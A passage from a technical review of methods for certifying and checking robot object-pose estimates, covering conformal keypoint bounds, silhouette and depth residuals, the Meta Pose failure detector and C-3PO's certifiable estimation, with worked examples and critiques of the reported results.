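The threshold α defines a circle of radius α/pₖ pixels around each heatmap peak. With a probability of at least 90%, pₖ · ‖yₖ − qₖ‖ ≤ α for every keypoint, so all the true keypoints lie inside their circles at once. In the example, a keypoint with a peak of 0.8 gets a radius of about 6 pixels, and one with a peak of 0.2 gets 23 pixels.

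Yang and Pavone then define a pose as compatible with these circles if it places every keypoint of the 3D model in front of the camera and projects each one into its circle in the image. The true pose is compatible whenever all the true keypoints are inside their circles, so the set of compatible poses also contains the true pose with a probability of at least 90%.

The whole set is hard to describe, although we can easily test whether a given pose belongs to it. To get a single estimate, Yang and Pavone repeatedly pick three keypoints, choose a random pixel from each keypoint's circle, and solve for the pose. They keep the poses that belong to the set, usually about 100 from a thousand tries, and average them.

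The last step computes a worst-case error, which is the greatest distance from the average pose to any pose in the set, separately for rotation and translation. Finding it exactly is difficult, so the method solves an easier problem whose answer is never smaller than the true maximum. This takes about 8 seconds. The same calculation can be centered on a pose from any other estimator, so it can serve as a separate check.

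On LM-O, the sets contained the true pose in about 90% of the images with ε = 10% and about 60% with ε = 40%, as the theory predicts. Whenever a set contained the true pose, the worst-case bound was larger than the actual error. However, the 200 calibration images were among the 1,214 test images, so about a sixth of the test set was not independent of the calibration.

Sometimes no pose is compatible with all the circles. This is a particularly useful signal because it shows that at least one circle is wrong. If all of them were right, the true pose would be compatible with them. Yang and Pavone's method for averaging poses still returns a result in this case, because it samples poses without checking whether they are compatible. A robot's software would have to treat an empty set of compatible poses as an alarm.

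### When new images differ from the calibration images

The guarantee assumes that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. Yang and Pavone warn that this typically fails if the calibration images come from a single video, because neighbouring frames are so similar. They consider LM-O suitable because its creators divided the space of viewpoints evenly and took at most one image from each region. This addresses viewpoint, but a factory's calibration images would also have to match its working conditions in lighting, clutter and the state of its parts.

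Suppose a new lamp doubles every keypoint error in the example without changing the heights of the peaks. All the scores double, so the circles contain the true keypoints only in images that would have scored 2.3 or less before the change. If 12 of the 19 calibration scores were that low, coverage drops from 90% to about 60%. The circles stay the same size, so nothing in the output shows that the guarantee no longer holds.

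The resulting error can make the nominal coverage too high or too low. Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrated a network for YCB-V on 2,000 synthetic images and tested it on real ones. Keypoint regions with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the true keypoint 93.0% of the time, but those with a nominal coverage of 60% contained it only 47.4% of the time. Imprecise labels in the data set may explain part of the difference.

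Even when the premise holds, the 90% is an average. If one image in ten shows a heavily hidden object, the sets could miss the true pose in every one of those images and still reach 90% overall. Coverage also varies with the choice of calibration images. According to Yang and Pavone's formula, its standard deviation is about 2 percentage points with 200 calibration images and 6.5 points with 19.

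### How large the bounds are

A guarantee is of little use if the set is too large. Some of Yang and Pavone's rotation bounds reach 180 degrees, the largest possible rotation error, and so rule nothing out. Most of these are for an egg box whose labels in LM-O appear to be inconsistent because it is nearly symmetric. The network's keypoints often disagreed with the labels, and calibration counted these disagreements as large errors, so the circles grew to about ten times their usual size. Yang and Pavone see this as an advantage because the user gets a visible warning. But here the warning resulted from faulty calibration labels and would appear even for a good pose.

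Later work has tightened the bounds. *CLOSURE* (2024) looks for the centre that gives the smallest worst-case error, but Shaikewitz and colleagues point out that it relies on sampling from inside the set and so gives up the guarantee. Their own method, SLUE, encloses the set in an ellipsoid, whereas Yang and Pavone's bounds amount to a ball. A single camera measures sideways position much better than distance. An ellipsoid suits this because it can be long in the direction of distance and narrow in the others, while a ball has to be as wide as the uncertainty in distance.

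SLUE's translation bounds are several orders of magnitude smaller in volume than those of earlier methods. Its rotation bounds are clearly better only in the fast version, which takes 39 milliseconds. A tighter version takes about half a second, compared with 3.7 seconds for Yang and Pavone's method on the same computer.

The bounds are still large for precise work. On LM-O, the median volume of the tighter translation bound is 0.00029 cubic metres, equal to a ball of radius 41 mm. On YCB-V, the median rotation bound corresponds to about 34 degrees in every direction. The memory module described earlier needs to be within 0.5 mm and 2 degrees.

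SLUE also starts from a weaker guarantee. Yang and Pavone calibrate on the worst keypoint in each image, so their 90% guarantee covers all the keypoints together, while Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrate each keypoint separately. With ten keypoints at 90% each, the chance that all ten regions contain their keypoints could be as low as zero, and is 35% if the errors are independent. On LM-O, the regions contained 90.7% of the individual keypoints, but the resulting pose sets contained only 68.5% of the true poses. The fast version's ellipsoids contained 91.1% because they are larger than the sets they enclose, which Shaikewitz and colleagues call a coincidence. A tighter ellipsoid adds less extra volume, so its coverage could be closer to 68.5%.

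### What a wide set and a narrow set signal

If a pose set extends beyond the task's tolerance, the keypoint regions allow at least one pose at which the task would fail, so the robot has a reason to take another image or pick a different part. This may be a false alarm, since a loose bound or bad calibration labels also widen the set, but a false alarm only wastes time. A low confidence score or strong disagreement between estimators justifies the same caution, though neither shows which other poses are possible.

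A narrow set is much weaker evidence. The radius of each circle is α/pₖ, so high peaks make the set small whether or not they are in the right place. If the network places the glue bottle's keypoints where they would be if the bottle were turned around, and all the peaks are high, it produces a narrow set around the flipped pose. Such misses count toward the 10% that the guarantee allows on images like the calibration images, but the guarantee doesn't limit how often they happen on unfamiliar images.

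Yang and Pavone rescale each heatmap so that its values add up to 1, which can make this worse because it removes the difference between a strong response and a weak one. For example, a heatmap that is zero everywhere except for a value of 0.02 at one pixel ends up with a peak of 1 and the smallest possible circle.

The set also inherits any error in the 3D model, such as a wrong size, even if the network locates every keypoint perfectly.

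How much these limits matter depends on what the robot does with the set. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses conformal sets for the future positions of a person's joints as input to a software layer that keeps the robot's motion safe. A robot avoiding a person can stay clear of the whole set, so a wide set only leaves it less room and slows it down. To grasp a part, however, a robot must commit to one pose, so the set has to be narrow and in the right place. Checking that it is in the right place requires evidence from a source other than the keypoint network.

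## Checking a pose against the image and depth data

Given a pose and a 3D model of the object, software can predict the pixel where each keypoint should appear, the object's outline and the distance to its surface. A residual is the difference between one of these predictions and the sensor data.

How strongly a small residual supports a pose depends on whether the estimator has already used the same data. A PnP solver finds the pose that best fits the keypoints, so a good fit to them partly results from the optimization. A good fit to a depth image that the estimator never received is much stronger evidence that the pose is correct.

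### Keypoint distances and reprojection error

The cheapest residuals need only the keypoints. Let qₖ be the pixel where the network located keypoint k, rₖ the pixel where the estimated pose puts it, and z the object's estimated distance from the camera. For a failure detector called Meta Pose, Chan computes

- z · ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖ for every pair of keypoints, and
- z · ‖qₖ − rₖ‖, the scaled reprojection error, for every keypoint.

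Multiplying by z compensates for objects looking smaller from further away. With a focal length of 600 pixels, two corners 10 cm apart and at the same depth are 100 pixels apart in the image at 0.6 m and 50 pixels apart at 1.2 m. Multiplying the pixel distance by z in metres gives 60 in both cases.

The distance between two keypoints in the image changes as the object turns, so it has no single correct value. If the line between them starts parallel to the image plane and tilts 60 degrees away from it, the distance roughly halves. Meta Pose therefore needs labelled examples to learn which combinations of distances indicate a bad pose.

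Reprojection error is easier to interpret, but the solver has already made it as small as it can. Each keypoint supplies two image coordinates, and the solver adjusts six pose parameters. With three keypoints, the solver can usually fit all six coordinates exactly, so the error is zero even if the network misplaced every keypoint. Ten keypoints supply 20 coordinates, 14 more than the number of parameters, so misplaced keypoints can show up as reprojection error. RANSAC helps because it leaves keypoints that don't fit out of the pose estimate, so a single misplaced keypoint keeps its large error instead of pulling the pose towards itself.

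Neither residual uses new data, since the estimator computed the pose from the same keypoints. They reveal keypoints that contradict one another.

### Why one image hardly shows a depth error

Suppose the focal length is 600 pixels, the object is 0.6 m away, and a point on its model lies 5 cm to the side of the optical axis, the line straight out from the camera. The point appears 600 × 0.05 / 0.6 = 50 pixels from the image centre.

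If the estimated pose is 1 cm too far to the side, the point moves to 600 × 0.06 / 0.6 = 60 pixels, a shift of 10 pixels. If the pose is 1 cm too far away, the point moves to 600 × 0.05 / 0.61 = 49.2 pixels, a shift of 0.8 pixels. A small sideways error ΔX shifts a point by f·ΔX/Z, while a small depth error ΔZ shifts it by f·X·ΔZ/Z². A depth error therefore shifts the point X/Z times as far as a sideways error of the same size, which is one twelfth as far in this example.

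A point on the optical axis would not move. The estimate would have to be 10 cm too close or 15 cm too far away to move the example point by 10 pixels. A one-pixel error in locating the point can therefore hide a depth error of 1 cm.

*6-DoF Pose Estimation of Household Objects for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) identifies mistakes along the line of sight as a significant source of error in pose estimates. Correcting the poses of three estimators with depth data greatly improved their alignment in space, by 25% for CosyPose, but slightly worsened their alignment in the image. A check based on the image alone would therefore have favoured the less accurate, uncorrected poses.

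### Silhouette overlap

A silhouette check renders the 3D model in the estimated pose and compares the area it covers, M′, with the object's mask M, the pixels that a segmentation network assigns to the object. The usual measure is intersection over union:

IoU = |M′ ∩ M| / |M′ ∪ M|.

IoU is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas that don't overlap. If the object in the example is a flat plate 10 cm square, facing the camera, the 1 cm sideways error lowers IoU to 0.82, but the 1 cm depth error lowers it only to 0.97.

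Many estimators start with a mask and use it to crop the image, so comparing the pose with that mask adds no new data. The comparison can still be useful because the later stage that computes the pose often doesn't fit the outline directly. *MaskVal* (Quentin and Goehring, 2024) checks poses from the estimator GDR-Net against the masks from its own first stage, so the main extra work is one rendering per pose. The uncertainty score is 1 − IoU. When less than 80% of the object is in the camera's field of view, the method first multiplies IoU by the visible share.

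The silhouette score was tested on two car parts, a reflective antenna and a handle, and compared with the ADD disagreement between two copies of GDR-Net trained on different renderings. On synthetic images, the rank correlation with the true error was 0.72 and 0.70 for the silhouette score, and 0.58 and 0.56 for disagreement. A robot then moved real parts from a conveyor belt into a container, using 40 of each part to test each score. It grasped a part if the uncertainty was low, moved to take another image if it was moderate, and kept searching if it was high.

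| Part and measure | No check | Disagreement | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna, precision | 90.0% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Antenna, recall | 82.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Handle, precision | 61.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Handle, recall | 50.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

Precision here is the share of attempts that ended without a collision or a failed placement, and recall is the share of parts placed within the time limit. Recall rose even though the check rejects poses, because the robot spent less time reaching into empty space.

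Quentin and Goehring chose the thresholds on synthetic images so that 99% of accepted poses would be within 15 mm. This required an IoU of at least 0.8 for the antenna but only 0.45 for the handle, so a threshold that works for one part may be useless for another.

Occlusion lowers the IoU even when the pose is correct. If another object hides half of the target, the mask covers only half of the rendered area, and a perfect pose has an IoU of 0.5. Chan instead measures the distance from each point on the mask's outline to the nearest point on the rendered outline, and uses the average distance and the share of points within 2 pixels. Hidden parts of the rendered outline then don't count against the pose, although the edge where the other object cuts across the mask still does. *UA-Pose* (2025) builds its 3D model from a few reference images, so the model can be incomplete, and it computes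 the overlap only for the regions that these images show.

As Quentin and Goehring acknowledge, even a perfect mask would not reveal the exact pose error. For example, a can turned about its own axis keeps the same outline.

### Similarity between the rendering and the image

The can's label would reveal the turn, so a check can also compare the rendering's appearance with the real image. Comparing colours pixel by pixel is unreliable because the lighting differs between the two. *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization* (2020) adds that most of the benchmark's 3D models have shadows and reflections baked into their surface textures.

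Researchers therefore often compare features that a network computes from the two images. Deng, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised 6D Object Pose Estimation for Robot Manipulation*, use an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and reconstructs an image from it. If c is the code of the real image and c′ the code of the rendering, their similarity is

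s = (c′ · c) / (‖c′‖ ‖c‖),

which is 1 if the two codes point in the same direction.

Chan runs the keypoint network a second time, on the rendering. If the network finds keypoint k at pixel gₖ, the residual is z · ‖qₖ − gₖ‖. A related feature measures the spread of qₖ, rₖ and gₖ around their mean.

A render-and-compare estimator such as FoundationPose has already used the image and depth data, so repeating the comparison with the same network would add nothing. For a keypoint estimator, comparing a rendering of the object with the image can use texture that the PnP solver ignores, although the keypoint network received the same image.

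*Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of industrial vision, lists occlusion, clutter, symmetry, and textureless, transparent or reflective surfaces as conditions that weaken this kind of check. It recommends using them to stress-test the check. Most of these conditions also cause pose errors, so the check is often least reliable when errors are most likely.

### Depth differences

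A depth camera measures directly what a colour image hardly shows. In the example, the depth error of 1 cm moves the plate's image by less than a pixel at its edge, but it produces a difference of 10 mm at every pixel on the plate. If D is the measured depth, D′ the rendered depth and Ω a set of pixels, the simplest residual is the mean difference

e = (1/|Ω|) Σ |D′(u) − D(u)|, summed over all pixels u in Ω.

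The depth data is new data for an estimator that uses only colour, but not for FoundationPose or any system that ends with ICP.

When another object stands in front of the target, even a correct pose gives a large difference between rendered and measured depth. *G6D* (Liang, Chen et al., 2026) therefore uses only pixels that have a valid depth measurement and belong to both the mask and the rendered object. This also excludes any part of the rendered object that extends beyond the mask, so *G6D* adds 1 − IoU to the depth term.

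*SporeAgent* (2022) instead scores every pixel that either the rendered object or the masked measurement covers. It also compares the surface normals, the directions in which the surface faces. With φ as the angle between the rendered and measured normals, the score of a pixel is

½ · [1 − min(1, |D′ − D| / τ₁)] + ½ · [1 − min(1, (1 − cos φ) / τ₂)],

where τ₁ and τ₂ are limits that the developer sets. If τ₁ is 20 mm, a difference of 10 mm halves the depth part of the score and any difference of 20 mm or more reduces it to zero. One wildly wrong measurement therefore can't outweigh hundreds of good ones.

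Residuals can still be informative when the estimator has used the data. Sarowar and Kim (2026), in *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability*, computed ten features for each FoundationPose estimate, including the median distance from the measured points to the model's surface and the share of the mask outside the model's outline. For each new image, they found the 64 most similar annotated images of the same object and used FoundationPose's errors on those images to predict how uncertain the new pose was. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.40 for rotation and 0.65 for translation. When they predicted uncertainty without the features, using all annotated images of the object, the correlation was 0.32 for rotation and 0.38 for translation.

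Three of the ten features describe the viewing direction, so the improvement isn't due to the fit alone. The relation between fit and rotation error also depends on the object. When Sarowar and Kim used annotated images of other objects and left out the viewing direction, the correlation fell to 0.10 for rotation but was still 0.44 for translation.

### A test with two thresholds

Deng and colleagues combined colour and depth in a test for a robot that labels its own training images. A camera on the robot's hand photographs a group of objects, and the system estimates their poses with a particle filter, which maintains many guesses at once and gives more weight to those that match the image. It refines each result with depth data and then declares a failure if

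s < 0.5 or e > 0.03 m.

After a failure, the system estimates the object's pose again from scratch. A pose must pass both the depth test and the appearance test, so an estimate at the right distance but in the wrong orientation can pass on depth and still fail on appearance. Requiring both also causes more false alarms, since either test can reject a good pose.

Both tests reuse data that helped produce the pose. The particle filter weights its guesses with the same auto-encoder, and the refinement step fits the pose to the same depth image. The depth test, as the paper defines it, is also weak because it counts only pixels whose measured depth was within 2 cm of the depth rendered before refinement. Refinement then moves the model closer to those points, so their mean difference should rarely exceed 3 cm. A badly wrong pose might leave only a few pixels to compare, but the mean doesn't show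 how many there are.

The robot collected 22,851 labelled views of objects in about 12 hours. It succeeded in 14 of 30 grasping trials before the system trained on these views, and in 26 of 30 afterwards. The accepted poses were therefore good enough to be useful as labels, but the paper does not report how many bad poses passed the test or how many good ones failed. Pose errors caused three of the four failures after training. The test may have caught some of these errors, because a trial also counted as a failure if the system found no acceptable pose within 45 seconds.

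### Meta Pose: learning how to weigh the residuals

Instead of setting a threshold for each residual by hand, Chan trains a classifier to combine them. Meta Pose uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature fᵢ by a learned weight wᵢ and converts the sum into a probability of failure:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ))).

The standard version has three groups of features: the distances between keypoints, the reprojection errors, and one minus the confidence of each keypoint. A full version adds the keypoints found on the rendering, their spread, and the two outline measures. The masks for the outline measures come from Segment Anything, a general segmentation network.

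Chan tested both versions on the 1,214 images of LM-O. He split the images into five parts, trained the classifier on one part (about 243 images), and tested it on the other four. He repeated this with each part as the training set and averaged the results. A pose counted as a failure if its rotation error exceeded 5 degrees, or 10 degrees in a second set of tests. Of the underlying estimator's 9,192 poses, 51% failed at 5 degrees and 20% at 10 degrees.

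One of the two baselines was the uncertainty of the least confident keypoint. The other used conformal prediction. For each estimated pose, it sampled 50 poses from Yang and Pavone's keypoint circles, and a logistic regression predicted failure from the mean, variance and maximum of the rotation differences between the sampled poses and the estimate. The table gives AUROC in percent, so 50 is chance level.

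| Method | AUROC at 5° | AUROC at 10° | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident keypoint | 66.3 | 79.6 | 330 ms |
| Conformal prediction | 71.2 | 81.9 | 2,030 ms |
| Meta Pose, standard | 83.0 | 90.5 | 374 ms |
| Meta Pose, full | 82.7 | 91.0 | 1,220 ms |

The times include the pose estimate itself, so the standard version adds only 44 ms. At 5 degrees, it judged 78% of poses correctly.

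Meta Pose did not score highest on every object. For the power drill at 5 degrees, conformal prediction scored 87.3 and the standard version of Meta Pose 85.9. The largest gain was for the duck, from 54.1 to 84.1. The egg box rose from 68.6 to 91.4, but this result is hard to interpret because the formula for rotation error does not account for symmetry, and Yang and Pavone found the egg box's labels to be inconsistent. Some of its "failures" may be good poses with bad labels, and a classifier trained on the same kind of labels could learn to predict these false failures.

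Much of the improvement also comes from learning how much each keypoint's confidence matters, rather than from geometry. When Chan gave the classifier only the keypoint confidences, it reached 79.8 at 5 degrees, compared with 66.3 for the simple threshold on the same numbers. That difference is more than 13 of the 17 points gained. The geometric features are informative too, at 78.6 for the distances alone and 78.5 for the reprojection errors alone, but they largely overlap with the confidences.

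### Why rendering added so little

The rendering and outline features more than tripled the running time and changed AUROC by half a point or less. Chan therefore recommends the version without them.

A likely reason is that the keypoints found on the rendering repeat the information in the reprojection error. The network works well on clean renderings, so it finds each keypoint close to where the estimated pose puts it. The distance from qₖ to gₖ is then almost the same as the distance from qₖ to rₖ, plus some noise. On their own, the rendering features scored only 73.2 at 5 degrees.

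The outline measures did better, with 77.7 at 5 degrees and 86.2 at 10 degrees, so outlines contain information about the error. But a small rotation barely changes the outline of a compact object, and the keypoints already supply much of the same information. Chan notes that the result also depends on the quality of the masks.

Silhouettes made a much larger difference for Liang and colleagues, who warn that a low reprojection error doesn't guarantee a fit to the whole visible object. Their system estimates poses without a neural network, by matching small image features to 324 renderings of the object and using PnP to compute many candidate poses. On the 15,800 images of LINEMOD, the data set from which LM-O derives, 33.9% of the poses were correct after this step. Choosing candidates by silhouette raised that to 71.8%, aligning them with the depth data to 90.7%, and a final optimization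 of both the silhouette and depth fits to 98.9%.

The two results are compatible. Matches from one small patch of the surface can agree on a pose that puts the rest of the object in the wrong place, and the silhouette shows the error. Named keypoints are usually spread over the whole object, so their reprojection error already tests the overall shape. The tasks also differ, because picking the best of many candidates is easier than judging whether a single pose is accurate to within 5 degrees.

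The LINEMOD figures rely on annotated masks. On five BOP data sets, average recall was 79.7% with annotated masks but 58.0% and 59.9% with masks from two segmentation methods. Some of that drop comes from objects the segmentation missed altogether.

### How far the Meta Pose result extends

Chan tested one estimator on one data set. Because LM-O's images come from a single cluttered sequence, the classifier was trained and tested on the same arrangement of objects, and its performance in a new scene is unknown. The classifier also needs images from the target setting with known poses. About 120 were enough at the 5-degree threshold, but at 10 degrees, where failures are rarer, training on so few lowered F1 by about 5 points compared with training on half of the data.

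The near-perfect F1 for objects more than 80% hidden overstates how well the detector works. At a 5-degree error threshold, 98% of those poses were wrong, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of 0.99.

Meta Pose also ignores translation. Chan argues that translation errors mostly come from locating the object badly in the image, and that developers should address them at that stage. This is reasonable for sideways errors, but the depth error in the worked example barely changes the object's position in the image.

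### Keypoints that are all wrong together

Keypoint residuals reveal an error only when the keypoints are inconsistent with one another. If the network shifts all of them 10 pixels to the right, the distances between them stay the same, and the solver finds a pose about 1 cm to the side that fits them almost perfectly. The keypoints on the rendering also land in the shifted positions. If the heatmap peaks are high, nothing computed from the keypoints indicates a problem. A mask from a separate network could still reveal the error, since the plate's IoU would drop to 0.82.

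Flipped keypoints on the glue bottle are harder to detect. They also agree with one another, but here the flipped pose matches both the outline and the depth image, except for the slight relief of the embossed letters. ICP has the same problem. *Machine Learning for LiDAR-Based Navigation System* (2022) treats a large matching error as a fault but warns that a pose can be invalid even when the fit has converged.

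Only the letters distinguish the flipped pose from the correct one. Comparing appearance can detect the flip if the letters are visible and the features are sensitive enough to capture them. If the letters are hidden, the image is a degenerate input, and both poses leave the same residuals.

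## When fitting the data proves a pose correct

A pose that fits the sensor data can still be badly wrong, as the flipped glue bottle shows, because a very different pose may fit just as well. But if all the poses that fit the data are close to one another, a good fit does prove that the pose is nearly right. Talak, Peng and Carlone (2023), in *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation*, turn this idea into two tests that a robot can run without knowing the true pose. They build the tests into C-3PO, an estimator that works on point clouds from depth sensors. Their argument has three premises:

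1. The true pose explains the data.
2. The estimated pose explains the data.
3. All poses that explain the data lie close together.

It follows that the estimated pose is close to the true one.

The argument holds regardless of how the estimator found its pose. A small residual is weak evidence if the estimator has already fitted the same data, but here it only has to establish the second premise. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which concerns the data and the object's shape, not the estimator. Unlike a conformal guarantee, the conclusion has no built-in error rate. If the premises are true for an input, the pose error is bounded for that input.

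### The proof

Let X be the measured point cloud and Z the object's 3D model placed in some pose. Talak and colleagues write the measurement as X = φ(Z*), where Z* is the model in its true pose and φ describes how the sensor turns a posed object into points. The solution space is the set of all posed models that could have produced the data:

S(X) = { Z : φ(Z) = X }.

An estimate is observably correct if it belongs to the solution space S(X). The input is non-degenerate if the diameter of S(X), the greatest distance between any two of its members, is less than a small number δ, and degenerate otherwise.

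The proof starts with Z*, which belongs to S(X) because it produced X. If the estimate Z is observably correct, it also belongs to S(X). If the input is also non-degenerate, any two members of S(X) are less than δ apart, so Z is less than δ from Z*.

Real measurements contain noise, so C-3PO enlarges S(X) to the set of all poses that leave every measured point near the model's surface. The proof still works because Z and Z* both belong to this larger set, so the distance between them is at most its diameter.

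### What "close" means

Talak and colleagues measure the distance between two posed models with the Hausdorff distance. If D(x, V) is the distance from a point x to the nearest point of a surface V, then

d(U, V) = max{ maxₓ∈U D(x, V), maxₓ∈V D(x, U) }.

It is the largest distance from any point on either surface to the other surface. Talak and colleagues prefer it to ADD-S because an average can hide a large error in a small part of the object.

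If the estimated pose of the mug from the first section is rotated by 180 degrees from the true pose, ADD-S is at most 3 mm. The Hausdorff distance is 30 mm, because the tip of the handle is 30 mm from the nearest point on the mug in its true pose. This is still much less than the 140 mm between the tip's estimated and true positions.

The Hausdorff distance treats symmetrical poses as equal. It is zero for the can turned about its own axis and about the height of the embossed letters for the flipped glue bottle. C-3PO could therefore correctly certify a pose that puts the label on the wrong side, which would be a silent error for a labelling robot.

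### Testing the fit

To test the second premise, C-3PO samples points densely on the posed model and finds the nearest one to each measured point. The estimate passes if

maxᵢ minⱼ ‖X[i] − X̂[j]‖ < ε,

where X[i] are the measured points, X̂[j] the sampled model points and ε the limit. A single measured point too far from the model is enough to reject the pose. The test runs only from the data to the model, because the hidden side of the object has no measured points near it even when the pose is right.

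For the household objects from the YCB collection, ε ranged from 7.1 mm for small boxes to 15.8 mm for a pitcher. The researchers suggest choosing ε by searching over possible values or by eye, so that accepted poses visibly line up with the data and rejected ones do not.

### Testing for degenerate input

If the mug's handle is hidden, every rotation that keeps the handle out of sight passes the fit test, but two such poses can be 30 mm apart in Hausdorff distance.

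C-3PO detects such cases with keypoints. For the mug, the researchers choose one keypoint on the handle and require at least one measured point close to where the estimated pose puts it. If the handle is hidden, no measured point is close enough, and the estimate fails this keypoint test. If the handle is visible but the estimate puts it on the wrong side, the estimate also fails the fit test, because the measured handle points are far from the model.

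More generally, the user supplies one or more subsets of keypoints, and the input passes if every keypoint in at least one subset lies within a distance δₙ of a measured point. The test requires the visor keypoint for a cap, at least one of two handle keypoints for a pitcher, and at least one of four base keypoints for a power drill.

For the guarantee to hold, each subset must be an indicator set. This means that whenever the visible surface comes within a distance δᵢ of all its keypoints, that surface is enough to determine the object's pose. If the subsets have this property and no measured point is off by more than w, Talak and colleagues prove that a pose passing both tests has a Hausdorff error below

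ε + w, provided that ε + δₙ + 2w < δᵢ.

The first part of the proof combines the two tests. The keypoints lie within δₙ of measured points, which lie within w of the true surface, and the fit test places that surface within ε + w of the posed model. If the sum of these distances, ε + δₙ + 2w, is below δᵢ, the visible surface determines the pose, so a model that fits the visible part to within ε + w must fit everywhere to within the same distance.

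For a pudding box, ε was 7.1 mm and δₙ was 15 mm. If the sensor noise is at most 2 mm, the guaranteed bound is 9.1 mm. That may be small enough for grasping the box but is far too large for inserting the memory module. The condition also requires δᵢ to be more than 26.1 mm. On a box 25 mm thick, every back corner is within that distance of the front face, so the keypoints would form an indicator set only if the front face alone determined the pose. Talak and colleagues say that one face cannot determine the pose, so the guarantee would not cover such a box.

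### The keypoint corrector and self-training

A pose can only be certified if it fits, and a network trained on simulated data rarely produces such a pose from real data. C-3PO therefore corrects the network's keypoints before testing the pose. It adds a correction to each detected keypoint, computes the pose from the corrected keypoints, and adjusts the corrections by gradient descent to minimize

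(1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖X[i] − X̂[j]‖² + γ‖y − ŷ‖².

The first term is the average squared distance from the measured points to the model. The second, weighted by γ, keeps the corrected keypoints y close to the positions ŷ that the pose gives them. ICP also moves the model towards the data, but by changing the pose directly. Talak and colleagues found that moving the keypoints corrects larger errors. With a chair from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, a network trained in simulation got 68% of poses right with the corrector, but none alone or followed by ICP.

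C-3PO then trains itself on unlabelled data. In each batch, it keeps only the outputs that pass the fit test and adjusts the network to reduce their misfit. As the network improves, more outputs pass and become training examples. After this training, all of the chair poses were correct. For a car, none of the poses were correct with the corrector alone, but 80% were correct after self-training.

Because the selection uses only the fit test, wrong poses from degenerate inputs also become training examples. After self-training, every cap pose passed the fit test, but 22% were wrong. A rising pass rate therefore shows that the network has learned to fit the data, but not necessarily to find the right pose.

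### What the two tests achieved

Talak and colleagues counted a pose as correct if its ADD-S was below 5% of the object's diameter for ShapeNet objects and below 2 cm for YCB objects. The table shows their percentages as counts out of 50 tests per object. They report that number of tests for the mug and the cap, and the cracker box's percentages are consistent with it.

| Object | Correct, all poses | Correct, fit test passed | Correct, both tests passed | Share passing both |
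|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 68% (34 of 50) | 83% (34 of 41) | 100% (11 of 11) | 22% |
| Cap | 78% (39 of 50) | 78% (39 of 50) | 100% (16 of 16) | 32% |
| Cracker box | 68% (34 of 50) | 69% (34 of 49) | 100% (21 of 21) | 42% |

The fit test caught 9 of the 16 wrong poses for mugs, none of the 11 for caps and 1 of the 16 for cracker boxes. The keypoint test caught all the rest.

Finding no errors among eleven certified mugs is weak evidence of a low error rate, since the true rate could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. The paper lists ten objects for which the keypoint test could fail. If each object had 50 trials, as all the percentages suggest, 176 poses passed both tests and none was wrong. If the trials were independent, that would put the error rate below 1.7% at the same confidence level, but they cover only ten objects.

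However, 23 of the 34 mug poses that were correct by ADD-S failed the keypoint test. Not all of these were false alarms, since ADD-S can miss a misplaced handle. If the example mug is 100 mm high, the threshold of 5% of its diameter is about 6 mm, so even the pose turned by 180 degrees would count as correct.

The fit test alone also rejected many good poses. All 50 chair poses were correct, but only 6 passed. For a bed, 28 of 50 poses were correct and none passed, so a robot that acted only on certified poses could not have used any of the correct ones.

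For some boxes, poses that passed the fit test were less likely to be correct than those that failed. Only 6 of the 23 pudding boxes that passed had a correct pose, compared with 19 of the 27 that failed. All 16 gelatin boxes that failed had correct poses. This is probably because a single visible face is easy to fit, since its points can lie almost anywhere on a large face of the model. When several faces are visible, a small misalignment can put one point beyond the 7.1 mm limit, even though the pose is well within the 2 cm that counts as correct.

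### When the true pose does not explain the data

The first premise fails if even one point in the cloud is farther from the true surface than the noise bound allows. A depth camera can produce such a point at a reflection or an object's edge, and so can an error in the mask that separates the object from its surroundings. This usually causes a false alarm, because the correct pose leaves the stray point too far from the model. But the proof does not apply when the true pose doesn't fit the data, so a wrong pose that happens to bring the model close enough to the stray point can pass.

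The ShapeNet experiments hardly test this premise. Their point clouds come from renderings of the same 3D model that the estimator uses, so the shape is exact and no other object gets into the cloud. The YCB clouds, by contrast, come from a real depth camera.

A wrong 3D model can make the premise false in the same way. If a manufacturer shortens a package by 20 mm and the model stays centred on it, each end of the real package is 10 mm from the matching end of the model. That distance is beyond the limit for a pudding box but within the limit for a cracker box.

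The fit test did detect entirely wrong objects. Talak and colleagues took five estimators, one each for a table, a chair, a bottle, a laptop and a skateboard, and gave each one point clouds of the other four objects. None of the resulting poses passed. These shapes are very different, however, and the test is weaker when one object resembles part of another. In T-LESS, for example, a point cloud of object 6 can lie entirely on the matching part of object 7's model, so a pose from an estimator for object 7 can pass.

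### Keypoint subsets without a proof

The guarantee requires the keypoint subsets to be indicator sets, but Talak and colleagues did not prove that theirs are. They say deriving such sets is hard, so they chose the subsets by hand and judged them by the results. They leave a more systematic test, possibly a learned one, to future work.

For most objects, the subset is empty, so the keypoint test always passes. This assumes that any view of these objects determines the pose, but the results suggest otherwise for at least two of them. Only 90% of certified poses were correct for a bathtub (3 errors in 30) and 84% for a bottle of bleach cleanser (7 in 45).

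The results for the bleach bottle show that at least one of the theorem's premises failed. The bottle's limit ε was 11.4 mm, so under the theorem the Hausdorff error should be below 11.4 mm plus the noise. ADD-S is an average of nearest-point distances, and the Hausdorff error is the largest such distance, so ADD-S should also be below that bound, apart from small sampling gaps. But the wrong poses had an ADD-S of at least 20 mm. Either some measurements were off by more than 8 mm, or the 3D model was wrong, or some views of the bottle do not determine its pose.

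The subsets for boxes also don't quite do what the researchers intended. The researchers say these subsets require three visible faces, but two adjacent faces seem to be enough. If the keypoints are the corners, as the list of subsets suggests, each subset consists of one corner and the three corners joined to it by an edge, and two adjacent faces already contain four such corners. The difference may be harmless, since two complete faces show all three dimensions of a box, but it shows how easily a hand-picked test can differ from its description.

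### Space that the camera measured as empty

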